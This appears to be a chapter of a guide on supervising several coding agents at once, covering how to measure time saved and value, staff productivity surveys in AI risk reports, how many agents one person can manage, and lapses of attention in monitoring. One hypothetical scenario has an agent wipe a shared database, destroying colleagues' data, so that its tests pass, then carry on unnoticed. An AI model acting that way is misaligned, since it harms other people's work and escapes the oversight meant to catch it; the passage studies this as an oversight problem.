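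The staff and the judge also answered different questions. The staff estimated how long they themselves would have taken, while the judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have taken. Someone who remembered spending an hour reading code would include it, but METR's windows might not. Suppose the calculated factor for a day is 6x, the person says 4x and the true figure is 2x. The person has overestimated the gain by a factor of two, even though their figure is lower than the calculated one. A confidence interval doesn't help here, because it reflects how much the factor varied from day to day, not whether the judge's estimates were too high every day.

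### How to log time with overlapping sessions

Nobody has tested a complete procedure for timing parallel agents, but the studies and the example suggest the following one.

1. Before starting the agents, write down how long each task would take by hand, including the tests and checks it would need. An estimate made after seeing the solution is harder to trust.
2. Keep one clock for yourself, not one for each agent. Start it when you begin planning the work or writing instructions. Let it run while you read output, answer questions or watch an agent, and while you wait without doing anything else useful.
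3. Stop the clock for breaks and for unrelated work that you would have had to do anyway. Note the change when it happens, because you may not remember it correctly in the evening.
4. Start the clock again for review, repairs and combining the agents' changes. If a fault appears two weeks later, add the time spent fixing it to the original task, including any time a colleague spends.
5. Count the time spent on failed attempts, but credit them with no time saved. If you finish the task by hand after an agent fails, the task's time with agents includes both the failed attempt and the work by hand.
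6. To get the uplift, add up the estimates for all the finished tasks and divide by the total time on the clock.

The total is enough for judging an afternoon or a week. To compare tasks, the supervisor has to divide the shared time among them. METR did this for its heaviest user by splitting each ten-minute window equally among the sessions the person was active in. If Amelia dealt with two agents in a window, each task gets five minutes. An equal split is crude, since one agent may have needed nine of those minutes, but the shares always add up to the time she spent. Averaging the uplifts of the separate tasks can mislead her, because one task with almost no recorded time can dominate the result.

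Taking times from computer logs saves effort, but someone has to decide which pauses count as work. Earlier studies of programming students used cut-offs from five minutes to an hour. Hart and colleagues instead used a formula for the probability that a student was still working during a pause, which is about 56% for a pause of five minutes, 37% for ten minutes and 7% for half an hour. These figures would not suit a supervisor, who can spend half an hour reading code without touching the keyboard. Amelia could use her session logs to find gaps in her notes, but she would still have to record which pauses were breaks.

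Even a perfect log covers only the time with agents. If the three tasks might have taken Amelia 180 to 360 minutes by hand, her 180 minutes with agents mean an uplift of 1x to 2x. She should report that range, because timing herself more precisely will not narrow it.

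## Judging what the extra output is worth

Amelia's logged speed uplift was 1.5x, because three tasks that would have taken 270 minutes by hand took 180 minutes of her time. Suppose she would never have done the third task without agents, and nobody has any use for the result. The other two tasks would have taken 180 minutes by hand, the same time she spent on all three. Her value uplift is therefore 1.0x, even though she timed everything correctly.

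Extra tasks are one reason speed and value differ. Agents may also write longer code to do the same thing, and the parts of a job that involve no coding may not speed up.

### Tasks that nobody would have done by hand

METR (2026) uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that a person does only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time saving suggests. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) write that one of them began building personal apps with Claude Code once the model could produce a working app at the first attempt. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, which can feel like a huge gain in productivity. But he had done almost no personal programming before, even after earlier tools had made it faster, so the apps can't have been worth much to him. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, describes similar cases among the staff there, such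 as writing a program that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, or completely reworking a project's statistics for a single check.

Someone's decision to skip a task puts an upper limit on its value to them. If Amelia knew that a reporting tool would take 20 hours to build by hand and decided against it, she valued it at less than 20 hours of her ordinary work. If she now gets it with one hour of her time and still thinks that hour well spent, it is worth at least one hour to her. The speed uplift is 20x, but the tool could be worth between one and 20 hours of her other work.

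To correct her estimate, she can credit each task with the time it would have taken by hand or the longest she would have been willing to spend on it by hand, whichever is shorter. If she would have spent at most half an hour on the third task, she credits the three tasks with 90, 90 and 30 minutes. That makes 210 minutes of value for 180 minutes of work, or about 1.2x. The half-hour is a guess, and she should make it before the agent starts, because it is harder to call a feature worthless once it exists.

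Extra tasks can also be very valuable. If the reporting tool was worth 15 hours of work, Amelia was right to skip it when it would have taken 20 hours and is right to build it now that it takes one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a researcher at Anthropic told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. The value of these extra experiments depends on their results. A commenter on the forum version of Kwa's note reported testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

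### How the choice of baseline changes the answer

In METR's example from the previous section, a person codes for four hours at four times their usual speed and spends four hours in meetings, for an overall uplift of 2.5x. Without AI the coding would have taken 16 hours, so, including the meetings, the person did 20 hours' work in eight. The 2.5x figure assumes that the person would still have wanted all that code without AI.

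Suppose instead that the day had four hours of coding and four of other work before AI. With the same tool and the same 4x speedup on coding, the coding now takes one hour and the whole day's work takes five hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.6x.

In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, Cunningham (2026) calculates the productivity gain differently depending on whether people's division of time is measured before or after they start using AI. Let g be the speedup on coding and s the share of the day spent coding. If s is measured before AI, the uplift is 1 / (1 − s + s/g). If s is measured with AI, the uplift is 1 − s + s·g. When half the day before AI was other work, the first formula can never exceed 2x, however fast the agents become, while the second has no upper limit.

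METR calls the first result the uplift on old tasks and the second the uplift on new tasks. Under some simplifying assumptions, value uplift lies between them. The old-task figure is too low because it leaves out what people gain by shifting their time to work that AI has made faster. The new-task figure is too high because it counts every task at the full time it would take by hand, including tasks that people would have skipped without AI.

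METR assumes that the value of an engineer's day can be calculated by multiplying the number of documents written by the number of pull requests and taking the square root. Under this assumption, one more pull request adds little value when an engineer already produces many of them and hardly any documents. The table applies the rule to engineers who spend half their time on code both before and after they start using AI. The rows for 2x and 5x are METR's examples, and the others follow from the same formulas.

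| Speedup on coding | Uplift on old tasks | Value uplift | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.3x | 1.4x | 1.5x |
| 4x | 1.6x | 2.0x | 2.5x |
| 5x | 1.7x | 2.2x | 3.0x |
| 20x | 1.9x | 4.5x | 10.5x |

Engineers can estimate their productivity gain by asking how long today's work would have taken by hand. When the speedup is modest, this estimate is close to the increase in the value of their output, but at 20x it is more than twice that increase.

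The ordering of the three measures holds only if people know where AI helps and choose their tasks accordingly. METR points out that people act on the uplift they perceive, which may be wrong. The ordering fails for Amelia's afternoon: if each task took an hour, her uplift was 1.5x both on the two tasks she would have done anyway and on all three, but her value uplift was 1.0x because she spent an hour on something worthless. So a supervisor who chooses tasks badly can gain less than even the old-task figure.

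### What technical workers reported

METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 and asked them about speed and value separately. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. The questions were about AI tools in general, not parallel agents.

Respondents gave a median answer of 3x to a question about speed. Three other questions were about value. For example, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

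METR had expected people to report smaller gains in value than in speed, because it suspected that they were moving into low-value tasks that AI had made quick. The results fit that explanation, but they compare one self-report with another. METR worded one value question, about the fraction of value a person would have produced without AI, to mirror the one about months. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match one month's work should answer one half. But the answers to the two questions differed noticeably, so a person's estimate of value depends partly on how the question is worded.

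The respondents estimated a median value uplift of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and they expected 2.5x for March 2027. They gave all three figures in the same sitting, so the rise reflects what they believed in early 2026 rather than a change measured over time.

METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. They knew that developers in METR's first trial had overestimated their speed, which may have made their own estimates more accurate, or too low. Their work may also differ from other people's, or give them less freedom to shift towards tasks where AI adds the most. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that its staff were more accurate, but the survey can't confirm this because nobody measured the value of anyone's work.

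METR also examined the seven people who had claimed at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others made claims about agents that METR found hard to believe. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or volume than in value. The last two had not given enough detail to judge. One would expect the worst errors among extreme answers, so this check is weak evidence about the median. METR considers it plausible that average gains were as high as people reported, but suspects that they might have given lower answers if they had thought for longer.

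Satisfaction is an even poorer guide to time saved. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commit*, surveyed nearly 3,000 developers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot. While 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with it, around 60% reported saving less than an hour a week. The correlation between the two answers was only 0.34. Nearly 400 developers were very satisfied but reported saving no more than half an hour a week.

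They may have been right about the tool's value. In interviews with 11 developers, Chen and colleagues found that people also cared about benefits that an estimate of hours saved this week leaves out, such as being less frustrated and depending less on colleagues for help. Some of the effects the developers raised take years to appear, such as whether they keep their technical expertise and still feel that the code is theirs.

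### What eight times as much code is worth

The amount of code is much easier to measure than its value. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its typical engineer had merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024, and that as of May Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged. Kwa tried to estimate how much more useful this had made the company's researchers.

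Kwa starts with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = C^β · W^(1−β)

Y is the value of a researcher's output, C is the amount of code, W is the amount of other work, such as planning experiments and discussing results, and β is the share of time that went to coding before AI. If code grows by a factor of M and the other work stays the same, value grows by a factor of M^β. If half of the time went to coding, eight times as much code multiplies value by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Value grows less than the amount of code because additional code becomes less and less useful when the other work doesn't grow with it.

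The result depends heavily on β. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of the values people considered reasonable when asked, and says a fuller analysis should vary it. The formula would give 1.9x if coding had taken 30% of researchers' time and 4.3x if it had taken 70%.

The formula also assumes a particular degree to which code can replace other work. When Kwa varied this assumption over a wide range, the answer stayed between 2.75x and 2.91x. To see why, suppose that other work were a strict bottleneck and more code was useless without more planning. Researchers would then spend the time AI saved them on more planning, and their code output could at most double. It grew eightfold, which suggests that they found the additional code worth their time.

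But that inference works only if researchers choose what to write by its value to the research. Kwa admits this is doubtful, because writing code with AI can simply be fun. In METR's first trial, developers kept using AI while it slowed them down.

AI also speeds up work on routine code more than work on code where mistakes do a lot of harm, and an AI-written change may need more lines to do the same job. Kwa estimated the second effect by comparing the length of the code that ten developers in METR's early-2025 trial wrote with and without AI. The AI-assisted code was between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long, with a rough central estimate of 1.83. At that estimate, eight times as much code would amount to about 4.4 times as much after adjusting for length.

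| Assumption about the code | Researcher's uplift |
|---|---|
| Every line is as useful as before AI | 2.8x |
| AI speeds up important code less than routine code | 2.3x to 2.7x |
| The same, and AI-assisted code is 1.83 times as long | 1.8x to 2.1x |

These figures don't yet discount code that works but hardly matters, like the project diagrams at METR. Under the simple formula, uplift is below 2x if useful code has grown less than fourfold, which happens if fewer than half of the merged lines are worth as much as a line written before AI. If there is 4.4 times as much code after adjusting to the old length, and a quarter of that is worthless, the uplift is about 1.8x.

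Kwa doubts that extra length explains most of the increase. Code per person was 2.5 times the earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters, even though the newer models did not seem much wordier than earlier ones. The calculation also leaves out any help with work other than coding, and a speedup of just 1.3x there would raise the basic estimate from 2.8x to 3.2x. Kwa's central guess is about 2.5x, but others at METR disagree. By Kwa's estimate, the eightfold increase in code overstates the uplift by a factor of about three, though dismissing it as padding would miss a large gain.

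### Staff surveys in Anthropic's risk reports

A supervisor's mistaken estimate leads them to plan their own week badly. But AI companies have used the same kind of estimate to judge how fast AI is speeding up its own development, and that speed affects how much time there is to make new models safe.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and cited a survey of how staff used the model. METR reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It judged the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and objected to how Anthropic had framed the survey. METR had also found in its own research that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions. In addition, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the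 risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

In April, Anthropic reported a 4x productivity uplift among its staff from Mythos Preview, a more capable model. The figure came from a Slack poll of 130 people. Redwood Research objected in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that outsiders could not tell what the staff had been estimating. They may have meant that their current tasks would take four times as long without AI, or that AI helped as much as if everyone worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings. The second claim is much stronger, and Redwood Research tentatively guessed that the uplift in that sense was about 1.55x.

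Even a correct estimate of the staff's speedup would not equal the whole company's speedup, because research also needs computing power to run experiments. In Redwood Research's rough model, a true 4x speedup of all staff would make research about 2.15 times as fast if computing power for experiments stayed the same. Overall AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, because about a third of it comes from larger training runs, which faster staff do not enlarge.

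Between August and October 2026, METR staff looked at Anthropic's progress more directly, examining internal test scores, training compute and staffing data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3x or 3x.

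The main public evidence is an index that combines many tests of AI ability. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Readers cannot check all of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

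Brinsa reports that in informal polls during October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model sped up their own work 12x on average. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. The 12x and 2x figures measure different things, so the gap between them does not show how much the staff overestimated. For example, a researcher can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day but still wait a week for it to run.

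Doubts about the staff's figures were justified, but they were no reason to assume that the real gain was small. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. METR reviewed that statement and calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the company's indicators.

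The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

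## Choosing how many agents to run

A supervisor who believes agents save a lot of time will be tempted to start another one, especially while the others are busy. Whether another agent helps depends on how much of the supervisor's time each one takes. Robotics researchers faced the same question in the early 2000s, when they wanted one person to control several robots.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start with how long a robot can work acceptably after its operator turns to something else. They compare this with the time the operator needs to get it going again:

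fan-out = (unattended working time + interaction time) / interaction time

The time a robot works alone plus the time the operator spends interacting with it is the length of one round. Dividing that length by the interaction time gives the number of robots the operator can serve in turn before the first one needs help again.

Suppose each of Amelia's agents works for 12 minutes before it needs her, and she then takes four minutes to read its output and reply. A round lasts 16 minutes, so she can handle four agents. But she loses track of each agent while dealing with the others, and needs two more minutes each time to recover the context. Each round also produces code that takes six minutes to review.

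| What Amelia counts | Interaction time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| Reading output and replying | 4 minutes | 4 agents |
| The same, plus recovering context | 6 minutes | 3 agents |
| The same, plus review | 12 minutes | 2 agents |

If she leaves context and review out of her estimate, running four agents seems comfortable. Together they complete 15 rounds an hour, which creates 90 minutes of review for every hour she works. She may not notice, because an unread pull request doesn't hold up a running agent the way an unanswered question does. She has to review the code later or approve it without reading it properly. Wu and colleagues surveyed agent users, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents generate.

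The 12 minutes are a made-up figure, and real run times vary widely. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) usually gave agents small tasks when working on production software, and one said a typical run took between a few dozen seconds and a minute. Runs lasted 15 to 25 minutes for prototypes and among heavy users. With one unattended minute and four minutes of interaction, fan-out is 1.25, so a second agent would spend most of its time waiting. With 20 unattended minutes and the full 12 minutes of interaction, fan-out is about 2.7.

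A higher fan-out does not necessarily mean more output. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an operator can neglect a robot for longer if it moves more slowly. If Amelia's agents took 24 minutes to do the same work, her fan-out would rise from two to three, but she would still finish five rounds an hour. Writing more detailed instructions can also lengthen the unattended time, but the time spent writing is interaction time and can cancel the gain. The tasks also limit how many agents are useful. Amelia had five tasks but could start only three at once, so a fourth agent would have had nothing to do.

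### Waiting and queues

The formula assumes that a robot gets attention the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected this by adding waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = unattended working time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent works unattended for 12 minutes and then needs six minutes of interaction, the original formula gives three agents. If each agent also waits six minutes on average before Amelia turns to it, the corrected formula gives two.

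Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in an experiment in which 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones. A drone waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator just had to finish with another one first, and 264 seconds when the operator had not realised that it needed attention. Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The 36% drop was for the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator objected.

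One of the aids seems to have made matters worse. It highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, and operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The correction may also be too severe for coding agents, because an agent that has stopped to ask a question usually just waits, while a drone left alone can fly into danger. An agent that keeps working in the wrong direction is more like the drone.

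Queues form even when the supervisor notices every time an agent stops. Three agents that each run unattended for 12 minutes and then need six minutes of interaction would fill Amelia's hour exactly if each stopped just as she finished with the one before. In practice, two sometimes stop together and one has to wait, while at other times all three are running and she has nothing to do. She can't save those idle minutes for later, so she never catches up completely.

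The table uses a standard queueing calculation to show how much this matters. It assumes that both times vary randomly around their averages of 12 and six minutes and that Amelia deals with one agent at a time. The waits would be shorter if the times varied less.

| Agents | Share of Amelia's time in use | Rounds per hour | Average wait for Amelia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 3.3 | none |
| 2 | 60% | 6.0 | 2.0 minutes |
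| 3 | 79% | 7.9 | 4.8 minutes |
| 4 | 90% | 9.0 | 8.5 minutes |
| 5 | 96% | 9.6 | 13.1 minutes |

The second agent adds 2.7 rounds an hour, and the fifth adds only 0.6. Cummings and Mitchell cite several earlier studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. If that threshold applied to Amelia, she would pass it with her third agent, even though the formula allows three. These figures leave out review, and with it included, two agents would occupy 80% of her time.

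Handling agents' questions better could shorten the queue. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) uses a mathematical model of several agents that share one person's attention. It recommends that agents keep working after they ask a question and withdraw it if they find the answer, and that one system coordinate all their questions. The model assumes that the person's availability in one period doesn't depend on the period before, which is not true of someone who leaves for a two-hour meeting.

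### The cost of switching

Olsen and Goodrich divide a person's interaction with robots into choosing which robot to help, recovering its context, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. They think recovering context is probably the largest limit on how many robots one person can control, however capable the robots are, and they expect it to take longer as the number of robots grows. Cummings and Mitchell agreed that switching between drones takes time, but they could not measure how much because their software recorded when an operator selected a drone, not when the operator had understood its situation.

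The evidence on coding agents is mainly what developers report. Long and colleagues asked 16 Microsoft developers about their usual work before testing a tool with them. Fourteen said switching between sessions was mentally taxing, and 11 said they spent effort reconstructing what had happened in a session. Nobody seems to have measured how long this takes.

Even a small increase in the time Amelia needs for each round could cancel most of the benefit of a fourth agent. If having more to keep in mind raised that time from six minutes to seven, the same queueing calculation gives 8.0 rounds an hour, barely more than the 7.9 she managed with three agents. She would also be busier and have one more agent to pay for.

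She might try to reduce the switching by giving one session several tasks and moving between them. *Switch-SWE* (2026) tested seven coding agents in sessions that mixed several unfinished tasks. Their completion rate for the task under test was 11.5 percentage points lower on average than in matched uninterrupted sessions, and the cost went up for all seven. Adding a module that picked out the history relevant to the current task recovered some of the loss. For now, running fewer tasks at a time is safer than putting them all in one conversation.

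### How poorly people rate their own multitasking

Since it is hard to measure how much switching hurts their work, supervisors have to rely on their sense of how much they can handle. *Who Multi-Tasks and Why?* (Sanbonmatsu, Strayer and colleagues, 2013) compared this sense with performance among students at the University of Utah. The students rated their multitasking ability from 0 to 100, with 50 meaning exactly average, and then took a test in which they had to remember letters while checking answers to arithmetic problems.

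Of the 277 students in the analysis, 193 rated themselves above average and 54 below. Their ratings barely correlated with their test scores, and the 0.08 correlation could easily be due to chance. With a sample this size, the true correlation is unlikely to be much above 0.2.

Students who multitasked more also did slightly worse. The quarter who most often used several media at once scored 40 on the test, compared with 49 for the quarter who did so least. Yet the heavy multitaskers rated their ability higher, at 69 compared with 59. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues also cite earlier research by Ophir, Nass and Wagner, in which heavy multitaskers slowed down more than light ones when switching tasks.

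One explanation that Sanbonmatsu and colleagues offer for the inflated ratings is that people rarely get objective feedback on how well they multitask. That applies to supervisors too. Amelia never finds out how the afternoon would have gone with one fewer agent, so her confidence that she can handle five is weak evidence that she can. The study itself has limits. Texting in front of the television is not much like supervising agents, and the test mostly measures working memory and nobody had validated it as a test of multitasking. The study also doesn't show that multitasking makes people worse at it, since people who are easily distracted may do more of it.

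### The Microsoft interviews and the ParallelPilot test

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 practised users at Microsoft Research, most of whom had settled on running two to four sessions at once. Three was the most common number, reported by eight of them. The highest number each person had tried was usually between three and eight, though one had spread small, separate issues across 20 sessions in the cloud.

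All 14 interviewees described extra work coordinating and monitoring their sessions. One compared running three sessions to being a quarterback, and occasionally missed alerts when absorbed in one of them. Another used only one screen to keep track.

The interviews don't establish that three is the right number, because half of the interviewees were PhD interns, and research code may need less review than product code. Idle time, which usually led them to start another agent, is also a poor guide to how many to run. A supervisor who is idle now could answer another agent's questions, but may not have time to review its code later.

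Long and colleagues then tested ParallelPilot, the planning tool and dashboard from Amelia's story, with the 16 developers mentioned above. Fifteen of them described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced with parallel agents. Each developer spent up to 20 minutes on each of two small apps, using ParallelPilot for one and ordinary Copilot sessions for the other. The researchers varied the order and which app was used with ParallelPilot. Each app had six tickets (short descriptions of work to do). Two tickets required changes to the same file, and one depended on the result of another.

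| Average per developer | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they expected to supervise comfortably in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed input, from 1 to 7 | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control, from 1 to 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 |

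Tickets per minute rose by 63% with the tool. Developers' ratings of their control, their trust in the output and how well their interventions had worked changed so little that the differences could be due to chance, though a study of 16 people could miss a modest improvement in any of these. After 20 minutes with the tool, they expected to handle four agents comfortably instead of two or three, although they felt hardly more in control of the ones they had. One participant preferred working without the tool, partly for fear of giving up control, and admitted to "not thinking as hard" with it.

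The participants did not have to review code, manage pull requests or merge anything. The researchers checked that the reported tickets matched real changes in the code, but the result gives little evidence of whether those changes were good. It also leaves out the work that lowered Amelia's fan-out from three to two. If each ticket had needed six minutes of review, the average developer would have spent about 48 minutes on 5.69 tickets with ParallelPilot and 41 minutes on 4.19 tickets without it. ParallelPilot would then have raised tickets per minute by less than 20%.

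The test also does not show what an additional agent contributes. ParallelPilot planned the order of the tasks, warned of conflicts and showed which agents needed attention, and participants watched a five-minute video about supervising agents before they used it. Any of these could have raised output without more agents. However, six of the eight people who started with the tool applied what they had learned when they later worked without it, so the measured gain may be too low. Twenty minutes is also too short to show whether anyone could work this way all day.

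### Output and fatigue as the number rises

No field study seems to have randomly assigned developers to different numbers of agents and measured both their accepted work and their fatigue. At METR, the person with the largest estimated time savings also ran the most agents, but that person's work and habits differed from everyone else's.

*When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on fatigue. It surveyed 1,488 US workers at large companies about AI tools of all kinds, not specifically coding agents. Self-reported productivity was higher with two tools than with one and highest with three, according to The Decoder, but "plummeted" among people who used four or more, according to Fortune (2026).

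This survey doesn't establish that a supervisor should stop at three agents. Someone using four tools might have a chatbot, a translator, a note-taker and an image generator, none of which needs watching. The survey compared different people at each number of tools, and those using the most may have had the most demanding jobs. The workers also rated themselves, and in other studies people's estimates of their own productivity have been wrong by a wide margin.

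The survey's results on oversight are more relevant. According to The Decoder, workers whose jobs required a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. People can report fatigue better than productivity because they don't have to imagine a day without AI. But the survey was not an experiment, so the oversight may not have caused these differences.

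Agents seem to reduce developers' workload while demanding a lot of their attention. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% said that agents had reduced their workload. Half of all respondents reported a reduced workload but also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Those who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other work were more likely to say that agents had made their job less satisfying. Supervisors add agents they can't comfortably manage, perhaps because they type less and feel that they have time to spare, even though reading and keeping track tire them.

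Supervisors who finish more work may be working longer hours, which does not increase fan-out, because fan-out depends on how much gets done in each hour of attention. Scientific American describes a report on more than 500 developers by Multitudes, a company that analyses software teams. With AI, engineers merged 27.2% more pull requests on average, but also showed signs of working longer hours. The figures are not broken down by number of agents.

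### Signs that the number is too high

Olsen and Goodrich suggest measuring fan-out by adding robots until performance stops improving, though they admit this takes many trials. Amelia would need the weeks of comparison described earlier. Three agents are enough if a fourth doesn't raise her accepted work per hour.

Other signs appear within a day, such as a growing pile of unreviewed work. If Amelia starts the morning with two unreviewed pull requests and ends the day with seven, the agents are producing code faster than she can check it, even if she answered every question promptly. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that 79.4% of 33,596 pull requests from coding agents were open at the same time as another agent's. Different people may have been responsible for them, and overlap alone doesn't mean reviewers were behind, so whether the number of open pull requests keeps rising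 matters more than the number itself.

Amelia should also be concerned if she opens a window and has to read her own instructions to find out what the agent is doing, or if she skims a change because another agent is waiting. Repeatedly correcting the same agent is also a concern. One developer quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found it "mentally much less taxing to just code it up manually" than to keep prompting for the same result. It is easy to notice when this happens with one agent, but harder with five, because the supervisor works on something else between corrections and each correction seems short.

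How long agents' questions wait for an answer is a better sign of whether someone is running too many agents than how many questions the agents ask. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* finds that agents that make the best use of a person's attention may ask more often, provided they can keep working while they wait and withdraw questions they no longer need answered.

When these signs appear, the simplest response is for Amelia to start nothing new until she has reviewed the finished work, and then to continue with one fewer agent. She will occasionally be idle, but she needs some idle time to keep the queue short when two agents stop at once.

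## Noticing problems while agents are working

A supervisor with a manageable number of agents still has to notice when one of them goes wrong. Some errors build up slowly. An agent may spend half an hour rewriting the wrong part of a program, and a supervisor who checks late can still stop it. Other errors take only a second, and once an agent has wiped a shared database, noticing only helps with the repair.

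### How an error goes unseen

Suppose one of the retry agent's tests fails because the test database is full of old records. The agent resets the database, but the project's settings point to one that two of Amelia's colleagues also use, so this deletes their data. The tests now pass, and the agent continues working.

Amelia's agents run perhaps 300 commands that day, and all the others are harmless, so she isn't expecting this one. It is also a single line in a long log. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, while an average adult reads about five. Amelia could not read three logs in full even if she did nothing else. When the command runs, she is reading the page repair in another window. The retry agent has worked well all week, so she is in no hurry to come back to its log, and by the time she does, the line has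 scrolled out of sight.

To stop the command, or at least catch it quickly, Amelia has to look at the right window in time, notice the line and recognise the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of these are 25%, 50% and 80%. She then catches one such error in ten. If the agent's good record leads her to look half as often, she catches one in twenty. Because the chances multiply, being good at one step doesn't make up for being bad at the others. Even if she recognised every dangerous command she noticed, she would catch only one in eight at her original rate of looking.

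### Watching for a long time

*An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025) traces the systematic study of such lapses to Norman Mackworth, who observed during the Second World War that radar operators detected less the longer they watched. Mackworth studied this in the laboratory with the clock test, in which observers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular jumps. Occasionally it made a double jump, and they had to press a key. They missed roughly 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in the later half-hours, so most of the decline came early.

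Researchers have since found a vigilance decrement in air traffic control, nuclear power plants, security-camera monitoring and baggage screening, according to *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement*. They still disagree about its cause, which *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) describes as a central open question after more than 75 years of work.

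One explanation is that watching is hard work and uses up people's attention, which they need rest to restore. The rival explanation is that watching is too dull to hold their attention, so they respond automatically and their minds wander.

If exhaustion causes attention to decline, the decline should be steeper on harder tasks. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) cites several experiments that found this. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026) describes another, in which accuracy fell more over time when participants also had to remember locations. If boredom were the whole cause, a more demanding task should have kept people alert for longer.

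Other results fit the boredom account better. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (2016) found that people's performance declined less when they expected to earn money for doing well. That is easier to explain if they had been disengaged than if they had run out of attention, though a reward might also push people to use their remaining attention better.

Resource-control theory combines the two ideas. It holds that the amount of attention stays the same but people gradually lose control over where it goes, so more of it drifts to unrelated thoughts. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022) tested this theory and found that control declined along with vigilance. Exhaustion could produce the same pattern, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

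### Having other work to do

An obvious objection is that a supervisor of agents is nothing like Mackworth's observers. Amelia spends all afternoon answering questions, reading code and writing instructions, so she is too busy to be bored.

Being busy makes complacency worse. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

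After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. When the researchers removed the steering and fuel management tasks, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. So the participants could monitor the routine well, and neglected it only when they had other tasks.

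Some people in the constant group had a routine with low reliability, and others had a good one. This complicates the usual explanation that people stop checking because the automation nearly always works. Even mediocre automation may have this effect if its reliability is steady, because people settle on a fixed amount of checking and stop adjusting it.

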